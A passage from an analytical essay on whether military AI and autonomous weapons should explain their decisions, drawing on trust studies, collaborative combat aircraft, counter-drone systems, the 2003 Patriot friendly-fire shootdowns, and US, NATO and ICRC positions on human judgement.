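In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) compared explained and unexplained decisions in a pilot study. The study was for the same programme as McVay and colleagues' slides, which describe no such comparison. Smith's team recruited 263 civilians without triage training through Amazon's MTurk and Reddit. Each person made four written triage choices, then rated software decision-makers that had made the same or opposite choices in similar cases. One group could open explanations with a button,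 another saw them automatically, and a third received none.

When the robot's decision matched the person's own choice, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high, a statistically significant difference. Giving no explanations multiplied the odds by 0.64 compared with offering them through a button, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Showing explanations automatically made almost no difference.

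Smith and colleagues' statistical model does not support their conclusion that explanations had the greatest effect when people already agreed with the software. The effect did not differ significantly between agreement and disagreement, and the estimated effect was larger for disagreement. Without an explanation, the odds of higher trust were 0.64 times as high as with one when the software had disagreed with the person, and about 0.90 times as high when it had agreed. Explanations may matter more to people who would have chosen differently, but the study is too uncertain to establish this.

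British and American researchers ran another trial with British medics at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, which the UK defence laboratory Dstl published in March 2026, describes the design but gives no results. The researchers measured participants' priorities at a desk and in virtual reality, then asked whether they would delegate to a "medic" whose decisions they could review. Participants learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Withholding this removes the influence of their attitudes to machines, so the results will provide little evidence of whether medics would delegate to something they know is software.

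People and software can also share bad priorities. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which medics treat the wounded. A medic who puts her own unit first would closely match software that does the same, and might trust it for that reason, even though this priority breaks the law of war. A briefing should therefore state the software's priorities, for example "when injuries are equal, it treats the nearest casualty," so that a commander or a senior doctor can reject the rule before anyone depends on it.

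### Pilots and uncrewed aircraft

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft, to fly with crewed fighters. It signed contracts with Anduril and General Atomics in June 2026 and plans to have more than 150 of the aircraft by the end of the decade, ExecutiveGov reports. The jets' software should let one pilot manage several.

A pilot working with an uncrewed aircraft has little time in flight for explanations of its decisions. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 500 metres a second close a ten-kilometre gap in 20 seconds, and during that time the pilot mainly needs to know what the uncrewed aircraft will do next. A message such as "Breaking left, returning low on fuel" gives the movement first, then a brief reason. A fuller explanation can wait for the debriefing, when the pilot can replay the turn and ask what the aircraft would have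 done with more fuel.

Stassis (2026) reports in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, argues that simulations and exercises will be the key to trust between operators and collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs). In a simulator, pilots can see hundreds of decisions without risk and pause to ask for the reason behind one. But pilots who see only successful flights will learn to trust the aircraft without learning when to doubt it. The exercises should include faults that the aircraft's software has to report, such as a failed sensor or a dropped link.

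In September 2026, the Air Force was still working out how to win its people's trust in AI. Tucker's *Will airmen trust AI?* (2026) reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* (2026) calls for an urgent move from experiments to service-wide use. The service may therefore give people these systems before the doctrine and training are ready.

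Many airmen at Luke Air Force Base in Arizona were unsure how to use AI effectively within the rules, according to a survey with more than 170 responses reported in EIN Presswire's *Luke Air Force Base shaping how the Air Force integrates artificial intelligence*. Most of the uses described were office tasks such as drafting emails and summarising information. Airmen cannot learn from the software's explanations whether they are allowed to use it, so the survey supports the case for clearer orders more than the case for better explanations.

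Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programmes, wants to begin with narrow uses of AI. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argues that operators in these cases have a fairly good idea of what the result should look like and can check the AI's work. Explanations help most when operators can do this. As the task grows, operators lose that independent sense of the right answer, so they need the AI's reasons more but are less able to judge them.

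Defence against drones leaves even less time. In a September 2026 report for *Military Times*, Barrett quotes Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, on the need to trust a system when the threat is seconds away. Hiatt expects people to start inside the decision loop and end up outside it. He has a commercial interest in that change, but he is right that time is short. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If 20 arrive together, an operator who has to approve every shot has less than a second for each.

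An operator who has only a second to act has no time for a useful explanation. But the operator can learn beforehand which objects the system will attack, in what area, and what makes it hold fire. Afterwards, the unit can check each shot against those limits.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The inquiries into these deaths are among the clearest records of what a crew knew when it accepted a machine's output.

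On 22 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning from a mission, killing both crew. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that a Royal Air Force board of inquiry had found the battery mistook the Tornado for a hostile anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, and fired under its self-defence rules.

According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, the battery's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. The system had analysed the object's speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, using very broad criteria that covered missiles from around the world. The symbol showed the crew the system's conclusion, but not how broad the criteria behind it were.

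They also lacked information that might have corrected it. The battery's crew asked electronically whether the aircraft was friendly, but its identification equipment, which should have replied automatically, did not identify it. FlightGlobal (2004) reports a suspected power failure in that equipment, which the Tornado's crew had thought was working. The aircraft could have been saved if the battery's crew had known that a fault caused the lack of reply, or if the airmen had known that their equipment was not replying.

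FlightGlobal reports that parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, so the battery was operating in what the military calls autonomous mode. Here, "autonomous" means that the battery worked without its normal links to other units, though people still made the decision to fire.

The official accounts placed the blame differently. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty equipment. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that it found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within existing procedures. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* also lists the Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement and firing doctrine, and the crew's training, as contributory factors.

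The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the US defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance throughout the war. According to SpaceNews, the panel thought that the systems had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. The panel also found that systems for identifying aircraft performed poorly, and that the military could not combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

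An explanation on the screen could have addressed some of these failures better than others.

| Failure | What an explanation could have done at the time | What would have fixed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Very broad criteria | Told the crew that the match was loose | Narrower criteria for the missiles Iraq was likely to have |
| No friendly reply | Reminded the crew that a fault can also cause silence | Reliable equipment, and a warning in the cockpit when it fails |
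| No normal links to other units | Told the crew that nobody else had confirmed the missile | Working communications |
| Self-defence rules, doctrine and training | Very little, if the crew expected to fire on the system's classification | Rules and training that allow for false alarms |

The software might have displayed "Loose match on speed and descent. No friendly reply. No other sensor data." A person can read that in a few seconds. The Cove reports that three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction, although the crew had to decide earlier than that. They probably had time to read a short message, but they would have had few ways to check it. The message could have given them a reason to ask another unit about the track, if they could reach one.

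Even a perfectly faithful message would have left out how often such alarms were false. Suppose that 10,000 friendly flights pass a battery during a war. If 2 per cent of them briefly fly like a missile, and the identification equipment fails on 1 per cent, then about two friendly aircraft will both look like missiles and fail to reply, provided the two problems are independent. If the enemy fires two real missiles at that battery, half of the alarms will be false, and if it fires none, all of them will be. The screen would show the same reasons in either case. Narrowing the criteria until only 0.2 per cent of friendly flights matched would cut the expected number of false alarms from two to 0.2. A crew under attack cannot make that change, so it has to be made by the people who prepare the system.

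The other two incidents had the same background. In April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In the third case, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Fox News reports that the Defense Science Board still called the Patriot a substantial success because the batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. By this count, two of the 11 objects the Patriots destroyed were friendly aircraft.

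The failures were also known before the war. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel wrote that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled nobody had fixed it properly. Engineers and commanders could therefore have explained the problem in training, when crews still had time to use the explanation. They could have warned crews that the system sometimes mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles, shown them recorded examples, and agreed on what to do about a doubtful track.

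### What the US and NATO rules require

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The interface between people and the weapon must be "readily understandable to trained operators" and give them feedback on the system's status. These provisions do not require a weapon to explain each decision as it acts.

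The directive also applies the department's ethical principles for AI to these weapons, including one that requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods." Relevant personnel can include engineers and testers, so a system might comply even if its operator could not say why it chose a target. The directive exempts some supervised weapons from its additional senior review if they defend a site against attacks too fast or too numerous for normal decisions. Testing is especially important for these weapons because their operators have the least time to question the weapons' decisions.

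NATO adopted its principles for AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its strategy in 2024. The principle on explainability and traceability states that "AI applications will be appropriately understandable and transparent," including through review methods and procedures. The word "appropriately" lets each member state decide who has to understand a system and how well. A buyer who wants a robot to explain its detours has to put that in the contract and specify how quickly the robot must explain them and to whom. The contract should also name the edition of any rule it cites, since a later edition may change the wording.

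The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The human oversight duties that will apply to a hospital's surgical robot therefore do not cover a robot built only for an army's field hospital. If the army lent the same robot to a civilian hospital, the Act could apply to that use.

### The dispute over unexplained weapons

*ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Its argument starts from the law of war, which requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. Commanders have to make these judgments before an attack, so they need to foresee what the weapon will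 do. If it kills the wrong people, someone has to be able to establish why and answer for it. Commanders who cannot find out what makes a weapon fire cannot properly foresee its effects or account for them afterwards.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, accepts the duties but argues that explanations are seldom the best way to meet them. Some autonomous weapons have been in service for decades and contain little or no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, attacks objects that emit certain radio signals. A soldier who knows when it works and when it fails can use it responsibly, even without being able to explain its circuits. On this view, a commander mainly needs predictability, which comes from testing, training and limits on where and when the weapon operates.

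Wood makes the same argument for more complex AI. Some software is opaque because it has too many parts for a person to follow, and some because nobody can trace what a neural network has learned. Explanations help the engineers who design such systems and investigate new faults, but he considers explanations much less relevant to the people who use the systems in combat. He compares these users to soldiers who work with animals. A dog handler, for example, learns to predict what a dog will do even though the dog cannot give a reason.

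Wood also warns that explainability can become a "check box". If a weapon has an explanation function, officials may assume it is safe to use and do less to train people with it. The experiments on empty reasons give this concern some support.

The Patriot case supports parts of both arguments. The classification used preset criteria that an engineer could have read, so the system was not opaque in the way a neural network is. As Wood's argument implies, the crew most needed to know when it would fail. But Wood also expects simple systems to be transparent almost automatically. This one was transparent to the people who wrote its criteria, but its simplicity did not help the crew who fired, because the symbol on their screen did not explain the classification.

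The case also tests Wood's assumption that states acting in good faith will set weapons to avoid false targets, even if they miss more real ones. Self-defence creates the opposite pressure, to risk hitting false targets rather than miss real ones. If a missile would kill ten people at the battery and a mistaken shot would kill two airmen, a crew counting only lives would fire once the chance that the object is a missile exceeds one in six. A crew acting in good faith might therefore fire at an object that is probably friendly.

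Robots' software makes the comparison with dogs weaker. A handler works with one dog for years, and the dog changes slowly. A software update can change overnight how a whole fleet of robots responds, and the handlers' experience may then mislead them.

Explanations can partly make up for the limits of testing. If a weapon identifies 300 test targets without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 1 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is wrong less than once in 10,000 times, testers need about 30,000 trials in a row without an error, and the result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. An engineer who can see which features the software relies on may find a dangerous weakness much sooner, for example that it recognises military vehicles by the mud on them. Such explanations belong in the development and legal review of a weapon, where Wood also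 thinks they are most useful.

The case for explaining decisions as they happen is strongest for weapons that need a person's approval for each target. Without seeing the evidence behind a target, the person is only approving a label, as the Patriot crew largely did. The system should show what it detected, what it failed to detect and whether anything else confirms the target, and the person needs enough time and authority to refuse. A weapon that has to fire within a second leaves no time for this review, so its commander should instead get test results, a plain account of its known mistakes, and strict limits on area, time and targets. If the tests cannot establish how the weapon behaves within those limits, it should not be approved just because it can explain its decisions.

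### Explanations that help an enemy or excuse a mistake

An explanation can give an enemy the same information that it gives a teammate. If the supply robot says aloud that it has not scanned the far side of the wood, anyone hiding nearby learns that the robot cannot see there. Even a radio message that the enemy cannot decode can reveal the robot's position. A captured log is more serious because it may contain the robot's rules. An enemy who learns that the robot always detours around fallen trees can cut down a tree and wait in the wood.

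The unit can reduce these risks without silencing the robot. The robot can use a short-range link to an earpiece or a dimmed screen, and send only the reasons the medic needs in order to act. It can also encrypt its log and regularly copy it to a second store, so that investigators still have a record if the unit has to erase the robot's memory before capture. Some information will still be lost, because when any transmission could draw fire, the medic may have to rely on the briefing and on small signals, such as a light that only she can see.

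Explanations can also serve as an excuse after a mistake. An official could use "The target matched the criteria", even if it is true, to close an inquiry before anyone asks whether the criteria were right. Central Command's conclusion that the Patriot crew followed procedure was fair to the crew, but it did not settle whether the procedure was sound. The British board went further by examining the criteria, the doctrine and the training. A weapon's log should therefore record who set each criterion, when they last reviewed it, which known errors they had accepted, what the operator saw and how long the operator had to decide.
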